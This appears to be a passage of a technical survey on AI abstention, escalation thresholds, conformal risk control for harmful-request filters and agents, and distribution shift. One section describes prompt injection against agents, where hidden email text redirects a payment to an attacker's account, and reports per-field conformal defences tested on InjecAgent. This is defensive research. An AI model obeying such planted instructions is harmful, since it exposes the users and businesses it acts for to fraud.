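Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, applied penalties when scoring three commercial retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) products, which answer questions from a customer's documents. In August 2026 they gave each product the same 1,000 documents and asked it 1,000 factual questions, three times each. They didn't give the products the scoring rule, so the results reflect how the products behave as sold.

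For 18 questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer. The researchers counted any answer to these as wrong, even a correct one, because it must have come from the underlying model's memory. Each product had 54 such trials.

| Product | Declined | Right when it answered | Answered without a source | Penalty 1 | Penalty 4 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 98.0% | 12 of 54 | 0.925 | 0.862 | 0.757 |
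| Gemini | 0.2% | 97.0% | 53 of 54 | 0.916 | 0.793 | 0.588 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 11.1% | 97.5% | 9 of 54 | 0.840 | 0.767 | 0.645 |

The products were almost equally accurate when they answered, and differed mainly in how often they declined. Gemini ranks first on plain accuracy, at 96.8%, but OpenAI ranks first at every penalty tested, and Gemini falls to last at a penalty of 9.

That reordering depends heavily on the 18 questions. Gemini answered them 53 times, and 33 of those answers were correct. If correct answers to them counted as correct, Gemini would lead at a penalty of 1, with 0.938 against OpenAI's 0.929, and would stay ahead of CustomGPT.ai even at a penalty of 9, with 0.698 against 0.665. Whether they should count depends on the operator's losses. An unsupported answer that happens to be true is a loss for a law firm that needs every answer to come from its own files, but not for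 someone who only wants the right answer to a trivia question. Do Rosario and colleagues expect that a product that never declines would invent answers about private documents, because the model can't answer those questions from memory, but they did not test this. They work for CustomGPT.ai, which did not come first and was the only product whose prompt lacked an instruction to decline when the documents had no answer.

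### Announcing a reward for abstaining

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested a prompt that combines a request for a confidence figure, a set of payoffs and five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. The usual payoffs were +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, so answering has the higher expected payoff when the chance of being right is above 70%. After each abstention, the researchers made the model guess anyway to see whether it would have been right.

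On PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure facts, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of questions with the full prompt and got 36% of those wrong. Without the payoffs it answered 76% and got 43% wrong. The model therefore responds to stated payoffs but doesn't seem to calculate with them. The next table shows the results for extreme payoffs. Its first row matches the results for the prompt without the principles.

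| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Answering pays above | Selective error | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 41.8% | 90.0% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 44.5% | 94.2% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 42.5% | 90.6% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never | 28.5% | 67.7% |

Making the penalty for errors a hundred times larger should have stopped almost all answers, but it had hardly any effect. Raising the reward for abstaining had a much larger effect, though it was still too small. When abstaining earns 40, the model should never answer, but it still answered two-thirds of the questions it would have got right. The reward may be acting as a hint to be cautious.

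An operator that knows its error costs can instead ask the model for its confidence and apply the threshold itself. At the same answer rate, this gave GPT-5 mini a selective error of 32.3%, compared with 35.5% for the full I-CALM prompt. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the two methods were nearly equal, at 33.0% with the operator's threshold and 32.2% with the prompt. Only Llama 3 8B, an older and smaller model, did clearly better with the prompt, at 51.5% compared with 57.1%.

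### Changed beliefs and contradictory actions

A model that makes a bad choice when costs are stated may have misjudged the probability or misapplied the costs. Yamin and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish these errors. They took 200 cases from 20 datasets in areas such as finance, medicine and education. They first asked the model for the probability of the event, without mentioning any decision, and averaged five replies. Then, in a fresh conversation with the same evidence, they added the costs and asked for both a probability and an action. They used five pairs of costs and described each in eight ways, for instance as an insurance purchase or a bet.

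Suppose a model first estimates a 30% chance that the student will drop out. Once the costs are stated, it lowers the estimate to 12% and recommends no support. The estimate should not have changed, because the evidence was the same. The recommendation is also wrong even at 12%, because the costs justify support at any probability above 9.1%. If the model had lowered its estimate to 5%, the recommendation would have matched the estimate, and a test that only compares the two would have missed the unjustified change.

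One study tested six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, with 2 to 12 billion parameters. Without step-by-step reasoning, between a quarter and a half of the models' decisions contradicted the probability in the same reply. Larger models were barely better. Stating the costs of errors also shifted the models' probabilities by 16 to 24 points more than random variation between replies would explain. Step-by-step reasoning cut contradictory decisions to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger models, but the others still made them 15% to 50% of the time.

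Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned each model on its own earlier probabilities, paired with the actions those probabilities implied. This teaches consistency but doesn't correct any miscalibration. Training on short replies reduced the shift in beliefs to between 2 and 12 points. It also reduced contradictory decisions for every model, although 16% to 43% were still contradictory when the costs were described in a way not used in training. Training on step-by-step calculations worked better for decisions. On familiar types of description, under 2% of the three strongest models' decisions were contradictory. But on unfamiliar types, three of the six models did worse than they had with step-by-step reasoning before training.

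In another test, one or both costs were replaced with irrelevant text in half the cases. The right response to those cases was to say which cost was missing and make no decision. Without training or step-by-step reasoning, the models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11% to 43% of all cases. Always replying that nothing was missing would have scored 50%. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on this check to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93% for the rest, but the fine-tuned models still misapplied the costs in 12% to 27% of the cases that included both. The best arrangement for five of the six models, using one fine-tuned model to check for missing costs and another to make the decision, handled 88% to 99% of all cases correctly. In earlier evaluations cited in the paper, frontier models were imperfect but fairly consistent, so the high error rates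 apply to small models.

### When a model asks for help

An agent that can hand a decision to a person has a threshold for doing so, even if its instructions never mention one. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured this threshold for eight models on tasks that included predicting hotel cancellations and approving loans. Each case came with a simple statistical rule and a statement of how often the rule was right. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. The paper defines a model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it escalated half the time.

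The best threshold is 1 − 1/R, where R is the loss from an error divided by the loss from an escalation, so a model's threshold implies a value of R. GPT-5-mini's threshold was 53%, which implies an R of about 2.1, and GPT-5-nano's was 91%, which implies about 11. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the fitted threshold was above 100%, meaning they would usually escalate even when the rule was always right. These figures are approximate because they come from straight-line fits to data that often weren't linear.

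Neither model size nor the models' estimates of their own accuracy predicted the threshold. The larger Qwen3.5 model was more cautious than the smaller one (81% versus 56%), but GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. Mixtral 8x7B greatly overestimated its accuracy and still escalated most decisions. Replacing one model with another from the same family can therefore greatly change the number of escalations and errors, even if the instructions stay the same.

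Stating the costs helped most when the model also reasoned. The confidence threshold should be 75% when an error is four times as bad as an escalation. The table shows how often two models made the choice this threshold requires.

| | No costs stated | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

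The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the prompt and calculate the expected cost. It made only one error, in a case exactly at the threshold, and made none on a task that wasn't in its training data. But when the prompt no longer gave an accuracy, the model made one up, and its share of correct choices fell to about 84%. It had learned the arithmetic, but deciding when to ask for help also requires estimating the accuracy.

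### Decisions with no stated costs

People who use chatbots rarely state a penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues contrast expanding an acronym wrongly, which does little harm, with giving the wrong capacity limit for a lift, which could do a lot. A model that follows every stated rubric could still treat these two questions alike when no penalty is given. The researchers concede that closed rubrics, which leave the scoring unstated, are closer to real use.

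Good results with stated costs are therefore weak evidence of good judgement without them. Yamin and colleagues' small models rarely detected that a cost was missing, and the fine-tuned Qwen model made up an accuracy figure when it was given none. Poor results are more informative, because a model that answers too often when told it needs 90% certainty is unlikely to do better when it must also work out that threshold. That inference isn't certain, since a model may respond better to words than to numbers. In Zong and colleagues' experiments, the written principles improved Gemini's and Llama's choices of what to withhold more than the payoffs did.

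A direct test would use pairs of questions that are equally hard for the model but differ in how much harm a wrong answer would do. The prompt would describe the situation without stating a penalty for errors, and the evaluator would check whether the model abstained more often when an error would do more harm. None of the experiments above ran such a test. Kalai and colleagues suggest scoring closed-rubric questions by context in roughly this way, but note that it is hard to agree on how bad each error is.

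The objection matters most for general-purpose assistants, whose developers can't know what each user stands to lose. An operator with one known use can state the losses in the prompt or apply a threshold outside the model. Either way, the operator can run the complete system on its own labelled cases and calculate the average loss without assuming why the model abstained.

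## Conformal methods for limiting the error rate

An operator can use labelled cases to set a threshold as well as to measure a loss. Conformal methods set the threshold so that an error rate stays within a stated limit, even if the model's scores aren't calibrated. A poor model can also meet the limit, but only by giving vague answers or blocking a great deal. The guarantee covers one error rate, so the operator still has to work out what it means for the expected loss.

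### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a model reads chest X-rays and assigns a probability to each of four findings: normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity. Split conformal prediction turns these probabilities into a prediction set, a list of findings that contains the true one in a chosen share of cases, here 90%. The method has three steps.

1. For each case in the calibration set, calculate a nonconformity score, which is high when the model did badly on the true answer. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to it.
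2. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases, this is the 90th.
3. For a new X-ray, list every finding whose score is no higher than that cutoff.

If the 90th score is 0.85, the set lists every finding with a probability of at least 15%. If the model assigns an X-ray probabilities of 50% for pneumonia, 35% for COVID-19, 10% for lung opacity and 5% for normal, the set is {pneumonia, COVID-19}.

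The proof of coverage uses only the ranks of the scores. The score of the new X-ray's true finding is unknown, but together with the 99 calibration scores it makes a set of 100. If every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It falls within the cutoff whenever it is among the lowest 90, so the probability of coverage is 90%. Ties can only raise this probability.

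Exchangeability means that every ordering of the cases is equally probable or, informally, that no case is special. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable, but last year's X-rays are not exchangeable with this year's X-rays from a new scanner. Weighted methods, such as *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), and adaptive methods can partly allow for such changes. The model also has to stay fixed, as *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) specifies. If a developer retrains the model on the calibration cases, the scores for those cases will look better than the score for a new case would.

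### Conformal risk control

A set either contains the true answer or doesn't, but many losses are a matter of degree. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to any loss that has an upper limit and never rises as the system becomes more cautious. The invented filter's misses qualify, because lowering its threshold blocks more requests and so can never add a miss. The operator picks the least cautious threshold that satisfies

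(n / (n + 1)) × R + B / (n + 1) ≤ limit

where R is the average loss on the calibration set and B is the largest possible loss.

Suppose the calibration set has 1,000 harmful requests and the operator wants to miss at most 5% of such requests. A miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, so B is 1. With k misses, the condition is (k + 1) / 1,001 ≤ 0.05, so the threshold may allow at most 49 misses. The 1 added to k counts the next harmful request as a miss.

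The argument for this rule starts with a hypothetical operator who already knows the next request's loss at every threshold. This operator picks the least cautious threshold at which the average loss over all 1,001 requests is at most 5%. By exchangeability, the next request is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, so its expected loss is at most 5%. A real operator doesn't know the next loss and uses the largest possible value, B, instead. The resulting threshold is at least as cautious, and more caution never raises the loss, so the expected loss is also at most 5%. When the loss is 1 for a set that omits the true answer and 0 otherwise, the rule is identical to split conformal prediction.

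With 1,000 cases, the left side of the condition is 1 / 1,001 even if there are no misses, so a limit below about 0.1% can be met only by blocking everything. The minimum number of cases also grows with the largest possible loss. Suppose the operator calibrates on ordinary traffic and wants to keep the loss from harmful passes below 0.01 per request. This takes at least 1,899 labelled requests if a harmful pass causes a loss of 19, and at least 189,999 if a single pass could cause a loss of 1,900.

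Limiting the miss rate doesn't limit how many legitimate requests the filter blocks. Halving the filter's original 10% miss rate reduces the expected loss from misses by 0.0095 per request, so the stricter threshold is an improvement only if it blocks less than about 3% of legitimate requests, compared with 2% before.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on images of gut polyps, where the loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that the model failed to mark. They used 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10%, and repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data. The missed share averaged 9.87%, just under the limit, but its standard deviation was 1.14 points, so many individual splits must have gone over.

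### On average, for one calibration set, or at every update

Those splits are consistent with the guarantee, because the expected loss is an average over both the new case and the calibration data (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). An operator has only one calibration set, which may by chance make the filter look better than it is. In *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) calculate that with 500 calibration cases and a 10% limit, the true error rate has a 48% chance of being above the limit. For the filter, with 1,000 harmful requests and a 5% limit, the chance is also about 48%.

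*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) offers a stronger guarantee. The operator chooses both a limit on the loss and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, then calculates an upper confidence bound on the loss at each threshold. Starting from the most cautious threshold, the operator loosens it while the bound stays below the limit. For the filter, a 95% bound allows 38 misses instead of 49. The true miss rate then averages about 3.9%, so the added assurance makes the filter about one percentage point stricter.

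This procedure needs no correction for trying many thresholds, because the true miss rate moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. It can fail only if the bound is too low at the threshold where the true miss rate crosses 5%. Selective error can move in either direction, since answering fewer questions can raise the error rate among those answered. *Learn then Test* (2021) covers such cases with the same logic as the earlier abstention example. The operator keeps only the settings for which the data reject the hypothesis that the true loss is above the limit, after correcting for the number of tests. A setting can also combine several thresholds. The guarantee holds whatever the quality of the original model, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) emphasises.

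Operators often label more cases each week and recalculate the threshold. Even if each update has a 95% guarantee, the probability that all of them stay within the limit can be lower, because any one of them could fail. Hultberg and colleagues prove that if the data keep growing, corrections designed for a single sample size will almost surely let the error rate exceed the limit repeatedly. Their anytime-valid method uses a larger safety margin to keep the rate within the limit at every update with a chosen probability. The table applies each guarantee to the filter's 5% limit.

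| Guarantee | Misses allowed in 1,000 cases | Misses allowed in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| On average over calibration sets | 49 | 499 |
| 95% sure for this calibration set | 38 | 463 |
| 95% sure at every update | 25 | 414 |

To meet the strictest guarantee under Hultberg and colleagues' formula, the filter would have to block every request until the operator had labelled 138 harmful ones. The formula's margin shrinks as data accumulate, but it protects only against repeated checking, so the guarantee no longer applies if the requests change.

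### When an overall limit fails a small group

The filter's calibration set contained only harmful requests. This matters because in ordinary traffic, where 1% of requests are harmful, a filter that always answered "legitimate" would have 99% coverage and miss every harmful request. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) found that under an overall guarantee, coverage of the rare class fell below 1% in the most unbalanced datasets. Calibrating each class separately restored that coverage, with an average gain of 61.7 points.

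The same dilution affects AI agents, which act by filling in the fields of a tool call. An agent asked to pay an invoice may read hidden text in an email that replaces the supplier's account number with an attacker's. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied a filter that decides whether to allow each field. Untrusted text can legitimately shape the body of an email, but it should never set a recipient or a payment account. Fields that untrusted text should never set, which the paper calls targets, made up about 12% of all fields. If every violation is in a target field, an overall limit of 1% allows a violation rate of 1% / 0.12, or about 8%, among targets. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of such attacks, a single threshold with a 10% limit kept the overall violation rate at 2.9% but let through every attacked target field.

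To address this, Rahman and colleagues use a separate threshold and limit for each role. They replayed recorded runs of six language models and got these average results.

| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed if flagged calls are rejected | Tasks completed if flagged values are restored | Harmless fields changed or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
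| One conformal threshold | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| One threshold per role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

The comparison isn't quite even, because the single threshold had a limit of 10% and the most important roles had limits of 1% or 2%. The agents also couldn't try another approach after a block, so the task figures are estimates. But when the researchers applied the same thresholds to new attacks and models, separate thresholds stayed within the limit every time, with or without the conformal correction. A single conformal threshold did so 57.5% of the time. Separating the roles therefore mattered more than the conformal formula.

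Small groups have too little data to guarantee a low error rate. Passwords and other credentials appeared in at most 22 fields per calibration set, so the lowest limit anyone could guarantee for them was 1/23, or 4.3%. Rahman and colleagues pooled credentials with targets and commands to reach a 1% limit, but that limit applies to the pool as a whole, so the error rate for credentials alone could be higher.

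The rate also counts fields that nobody attacked. In the benchmarks, 85% to 94% of the target fields were attacked. If only 1% were attacked in normal use, every attack could succeed without the rate exceeding a 1% limit. Calibrating only on attacked fields avoids this, for the same reason that the filter should be calibrated on harmful requests.

Changes in the groups' shares also cause problems. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* calibrated abstention thresholds on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, with a 10% limit on selective error. It then tested them on a set in which half the questions were hard. The table gives the share of trials in which the error exceeded the limit.

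| Model | One threshold | One threshold per difficulty level |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% |

A single threshold also failed in 9% to 11% of trials when the mix stayed the same, so the change in mix doesn't explain every failure. The researchers had sorted questions by the model's own confidence, which might have created the problem. When they sorted by a different model's confidence instead, a single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials, and separate thresholds failed in 2% to 7%.

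The paper's full method also guarantees that the limit holds for all groups at once, by using a stricter confidence bound for each. When the mix was unchanged, this method eliminated failures for Qwen and Llama, but Qwen's answer rate fell from 84.9% to 47.8% and Llama's from 69.5% to 47.5%. An operator should therefore set separate limits only for groups where an error would cause a large loss.

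### Losses that do not fall steadily

Conformal risk control can fail badly when an operator uses it to limit the filter's total loss instead of its misses, because lowering the threshold can raise or reduce the total. A lower threshold reduces misses but adds wrongful blocks.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this with an example similar to this one. Suppose there are 100 candidate settings, each with a true error rate of 15%, plus a last resort that makes no errors. The error limit is 10%, there are 100 calibration cases, and errors at different settings are independent. A setting passes if it makes at most 9 errors, and each of the 100 has about a 5.5% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one of them passes by luck is 99.7%, so the rule almost always picks a bad setting, and the expected error rate is about 15%. With 1,000 calibration cases, a lucky pass is very unlikely, and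 the rule nearly always uses the last resort.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) bounds how far the expected loss can exceed the chosen limit. With 100 candidate settings and losses between 0 and 1, the excess is at most 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 calibration cases, 1.8 with 10,000 and 0.6 with 100,000. An operator with 1,000 cases who needs to keep the expected loss at or below 10% can therefore set the limit at 4.4%, provided that the most cautious setting meets this stricter limit. The maximum excess grows slowly with the number of settings. Doubling them to 200 raises it from 5.6 to 6.1 points with 1,000 cases.

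Another option is to replace the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. The adjusted loss never rises with caution, so the original guarantee applies. This works for losses that are already nearly monotone, but it is useless for the filter's total loss. The most cautious setting blocks every request, so each legitimate request would count as a loss of 1 at every threshold. Learn then Test, with a short list of thresholds fixed in advance, is a better choice here.

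Recent theory relaxes the requirement that the loss fall steadily. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on stability, meaning roughly that one extra calibration case has little effect on the result. A steadily falling loss is one way to get this. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) also relies on stability. Its method starts at the safe end and stops before the first setting that breaks the limit, so it can't select a later setting that meets the limit only by chance.

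Prinster and colleagues use this search to decide how far a new version of an agent may depart from a trusted one. They cap the ratio of the new version's probability of taking an action to the trusted version's. Raising the cap shifts the agent's behavior from almost that of the trusted version to that of the new one. They estimate the loss at each cap from records of the trusted version's actions, reweighted by the capped ratios. The operator raises the cap until the estimate, with a safety margin, reaches the limit. This lets the operator set a tolerated loss directly instead of guessing how much change is safe. The method requires the probability that each version assigns to an action, and it assumes that the agent's surroundings stay the same.

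### Acting on a prediction set

A prediction set omits probabilities, so it doesn't show which of its members are more credible. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that this makes it hard to predict how even a rational person would use one. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) propose that a cautious decision-maker choose the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad. The table gives the losses in their chest X-ray example, converted from a table of benefits.

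| True finding | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Pneumonia | 10 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| COVID-19 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Lung opacity | 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

For the set {pneumonia, COVID-19}, the worst losses are 10, 7, 7 and 3, so the rule recommends more tests. If the set has 95% coverage, then at least 95% of the time the loss will be no higher than the worst loss in the set. Kiyani and colleagues prove that no other rule gives a better guarantee of this kind to someone who knows only the set and its coverage. They also prove that a decision-maker who wants such a guarantee can do as well with well-designed sets as with full probabilities, a result that *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) restates.

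In their test, choosing the action with the lowest expected loss under recalibrated probabilities led to no action for over 60% of COVID-19 patients. The cautious rule, with sets designed for it and 98% coverage, cut this to below 10% and lowered the average benefit by less than 5%. Much of the problem is probably the loss table rather than the use of expected loss. In the table, unnecessary tests on a healthy patient have a loss of 6, and doing nothing for a COVID-19 patient has a loss only 8 higher than testing. If healthy and COVID-19 are the only possible findings, testing is worthwhile only when the probability of COVID-19 is above 6 / (6 + 8), or 43%. A hospital that finds the 60% unacceptable should assign a larger loss to missed cases.

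The cautious rule also ignores every outcome outside the set, which is dangerous when those outcomes are the expensive ones. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, calculate the highest expected loss that an action can have if the set contains the truth with a probability of at least 1 − α:

worst expected loss = worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

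The second term drops out when the worst loss is inside the set. The formula comes from putting all of the permitted probability α on the worst outcome outside the set and the rest on the worst outcome inside it.

Suppose the filter produces the set {legitimate} with 90% coverage (α = 0.10). Kiyani and colleagues' rule passes the request, because passing a legitimate request incurs no loss. But the expected loss from passing it could be as high as 0.10 × 19 = 1.9, compared with 1 for blocking, so Wang and Dobriban's rule blocks it. The two rules agree on this set only when α is below 1/19, or about 5.3%. An operator who chooses 90% coverage by convention may therefore accept a large expected loss without noticing.

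Wang and Dobriban's formula assumes that coverage holds for every kind of case. Conformal prediction guarantees it only on average, so the result isn't a strict bound in practice. Their experiments suggest that the rule helps anyway. With the X-ray losses above, it made fewer of the worst mistakes than Kiyani and colleagues' method but had a slightly higher average loss. When they multiplied the losses from the most serious errors by ten, the older method's average loss rose sharply as coverage fell, while the new rule's average loss stayed stable and the rule almost eliminated the worst mistakes. Its average loss was close to that of minimising expected loss under the recalibrated probabilities. An operator with calibrated probabilities and a sound loss table therefore has little reason to act on sets. Sets are more useful when the operator doubts the probabilities or receives only a list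 of candidates.

Operators can also take losses into account when constructing the sets. In an illustration by Bates and colleagues, omitting a stroke from a list of possible diagnoses has a loss of 100, and omitting "normal" has a loss of 0.1. Limiting the average loss from omissions, instead of their frequency, keeps a stroke on the list even when it is fairly improbable. An overall guarantee can hold even when errors are frequent among the cases that receive one action. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) constructs sets with a separate guarantee for each action, so a hospital could limit errors among the patients it sends home.

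A set can also determine which cases go to a person. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* finds that referring every case whose set doesn't contain exactly one label lowers expected loss when reviews are reasonably cheap. For the filter, that would mean reviewing any request whose set contained both "harmful" and "legitimate", or neither.

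## From test results to deployment conditions

Conformal guarantees and the filter's expected loss both depend on deployment cases resembling the test cases. Any difference between the two, called distribution shift, can greatly raise the loss while barely changing accuracy. Suppose the share of harmful requests rises from 1% to 5%, and the filter still misses 10% of them and still blocks 2% of legitimate requests. Its accuracy falls from 97.9% to 97.6%, but its expected loss rises to 0.05 × 0.10 × 19 + 0.95 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.114 per request, about three times the original 0.0388.

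### Changes in inputs, base rates and outcomes

What an operator can correct without labelling new cases depends on what has stayed the same.

| What changes | Example for the filter | What has to stay the same | Correction without new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs (covariate shift) | More requests arrive in Spanish | The probability that any given request is harmful | Reweight the test cases to match the new mix |
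| Base rate (label shift) | More attackers find the service | The mix of texts among harmful requests, and among legitimate ones | Adjust the scores for the new base rate |
| Relation between input and outcome (concept shift) | A harmless word becomes code for a drug | Nothing in particular | None |

A change in the mix of requests can make scores miscalibrated even if no individual request becomes more dangerous. In an earlier example, a fifth of the requests that scored 4% used a coded vocabulary. Those requests were 16% likely to be harmful, compared with 1% for the rest. If coded requests grow to 60% of that group, 10% of the requests that score 4% will be harmful, and the filter will pass requests it should block.

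Detecting a change in the relation between input and outcome requires new labels, because the requests look the same as before. An operator can count requests to find out that Spanish ones have doubled, but can't find out that way that a familiar word has acquired a new meaning.

### Correcting for a new base rate

Suppose the base rate moves from b to b′, and the scores were calibrated at b. Among requests with a given score p, harmful ones become b′/b times as common and legitimate ones become (1 − b′)/(1 − b) times as common. The corrected probability is therefore

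corrected p = (p × b′/b) / [p × b′/b + (1 − p) × (1 − b′)/(1 − b)]

An increase in the base rate from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds of harm by about 5.2, so a score of 3% becomes 13.9% and a score of 1% becomes 5%. The operator can correct the scores and keep the 5% threshold, or keep the old scores and lower the threshold to 1%. In the four invented groups from the abstention example, either change would make the filter also block the group that scored 3%. This would lower the expected loss from 0.114 to 0.076, undoing about half of the increase.

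The same formula corrects scores calibrated on a set in which half the requests are harmful. If the true base rate is 1%, a score of 90% corresponds to an 8.3% chance that the request is harmful.

The operator still has to find the new base rate. If the filter's error rates haven't changed, the operator can work backwards from the share of requests that the filter blocks:

share blocked = base rate × 0.90 + (1 − base rate) × 0.02

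At a base rate of 1%, the filter blocks 2.88% of requests. If that share rises to 6.4%, the equation gives a base rate of 5%. But the share would also reach 6.4% if the base rate stayed at 1% and an influx of crime novelists raised the share of legitimate requests blocked from 2% to about 5.6%. Lowering the threshold would then make the problem worse by blocking even more of the novelists' requests. Labelling 50 of the blocked requests would usually show which explanation is right, because about 70% of them would be harmful if the base rate had risen and about 14% if the novelists had caused the increase.

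### Reweighting the test set

For a change in inputs, the equivalent correction is importance weighting. Each test case gets a weight that reflects how much more or less common such cases are in use:

w(x) = frequency of x in use / frequency of x in the test

expected loss in use = average over the test cases of w(x) × loss

Suppose a test set has 900 English requests and 100 Spanish ones. The filter's average loss is 0.03 on the English requests and 0.12 on the Spanish ones, so the test average is 0.039. If half the requests in deployment are Spanish, each English test case gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each Spanish one a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and the weighted average is 0.075. The same method works for base-rate changes, with weights that depend on the outcome. Weighting harmful test cases by 5 and legitimate ones by 0.96 again gives a loss of 0.114.

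Most inputs can't be sorted cleanly into two groups, so a common solution is to train a classifier to distinguish test inputs from deployment inputs, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a test input probability q of coming from deployment, that input gets a weight of q/(1 − q). This method requires many unlabelled deployment requests but no new labels. When q is close to 1, small errors in q can change the weight a lot. For example, raising q from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the weight from 49 to 99.

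Large weights also make the estimate noisier, because a few cases dominate it. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use a popular rule of thumb for how many unweighted cases would be equally informative:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

The effective sample size for the 900 English and 100 Spanish requests is 360, so the operator should calculate confidence bounds as if the test had 360 cases instead of 1,000. With 990 English requests and 10 Spanish ones, each Spanish case has a weight of 50 and the effective sample size is only about 40. If the test has no Spanish requests, weighting can't make up for the missing data.

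### A limit on how far the loss can rise

An operator that can't predict how the cases will change may still want a worst case. Let P(z) be the probability of case z (a request together with its outcome) in the test and Q(z) its probability in use, and let the loss L(z) lie between 0 and 1. The rise in expected loss is

sum over z of L(z) × (Q(z) − P(z))

Cases that become rarer reduce this sum or leave it unchanged. Each case that becomes more common adds at most Q(z) − P(z), because the loss is at most 1. The rise in expected loss therefore can't exceed the total of Q(z) − P(z) over the cases that become more common. That total is the total variation distance, which is also the largest difference between any event's probability in the test and its probability in use.

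The filter's largest loss is 19, so the bound is 19 times the distance. When only the base rate changes, from 1% to 5%, the distance is 0.04 and the bound is 0.76. Expected loss actually rises by 0.075, about a tenth of the bound, because the filter catches 90% of the extra harmful requests, while the bound covers the case where it misses them all.

Operators rarely know the distance. Estimating it takes labelled cases from the deployment, and anyone who has those can measure the loss directly. With text, a sample also can't show how common each long request is, because nearly every one is unique. The distance can also be large even if the loss stays the same. If a service starts putting the date in every prompt, no prompt in use will match one in the test, so the distance is 1. The bound is more useful when the operator controls the size of the change. If new customers make up at most 2%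 of traffic and the rest stays as it was, the distance is at most 0.02, and the filter's expected loss can rise by at most 0.38 per request.

### Weighted and adaptive conformal methods

Weighted conformal prediction restores the conformal guarantee after a known change in inputs. In the earlier X-ray example, the 99 calibration scores and the unknown score of the new case each counted for 1% of the total. Tibshirani and colleagues instead give each score a share in proportion to its weight, then take the lowest cutoff at which the calibration scores up to that point make up 90% of the total. They treat the new case's score as infinitely high, which is the cautious assumption. Suppose the 99 calibration weights add up to 99. If the new X-ray is so unlike the calibration cases that its weight is above 11, its share is more than 10%, so no finite cutoff reaches 90% and the prediction set is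 uninformative because it has to list every finding.

The researchers tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, using 5,000 random splits of the data and a coverage target of 90%. When they resampled the test cases to favour certain conditions, the ordinary method's average coverage fell from 90.2% to 82.2%. Weighting raised it to 90.8%, although coverage varied more between splits because the effective sample was smaller. The test was favourable because the researchers had created the shift and knew the exact weights. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* uses the same strategy for changes in base rates, and Aldirawi and colleagues extend it to losses that don't consistently fall as decisions become more cautious.

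Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), needs no weights. It does need the true outcome soon after each prediction. The method keeps a working error rate a, uses it to set the cutoff, and updates it after every case:

new a = a + γ × (target error rate − error)

The error is 1 if the prediction set missed the truth and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a step size. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers a by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger, and each success raises a by 0.001. One miss for every nine successes leaves a unchanged.

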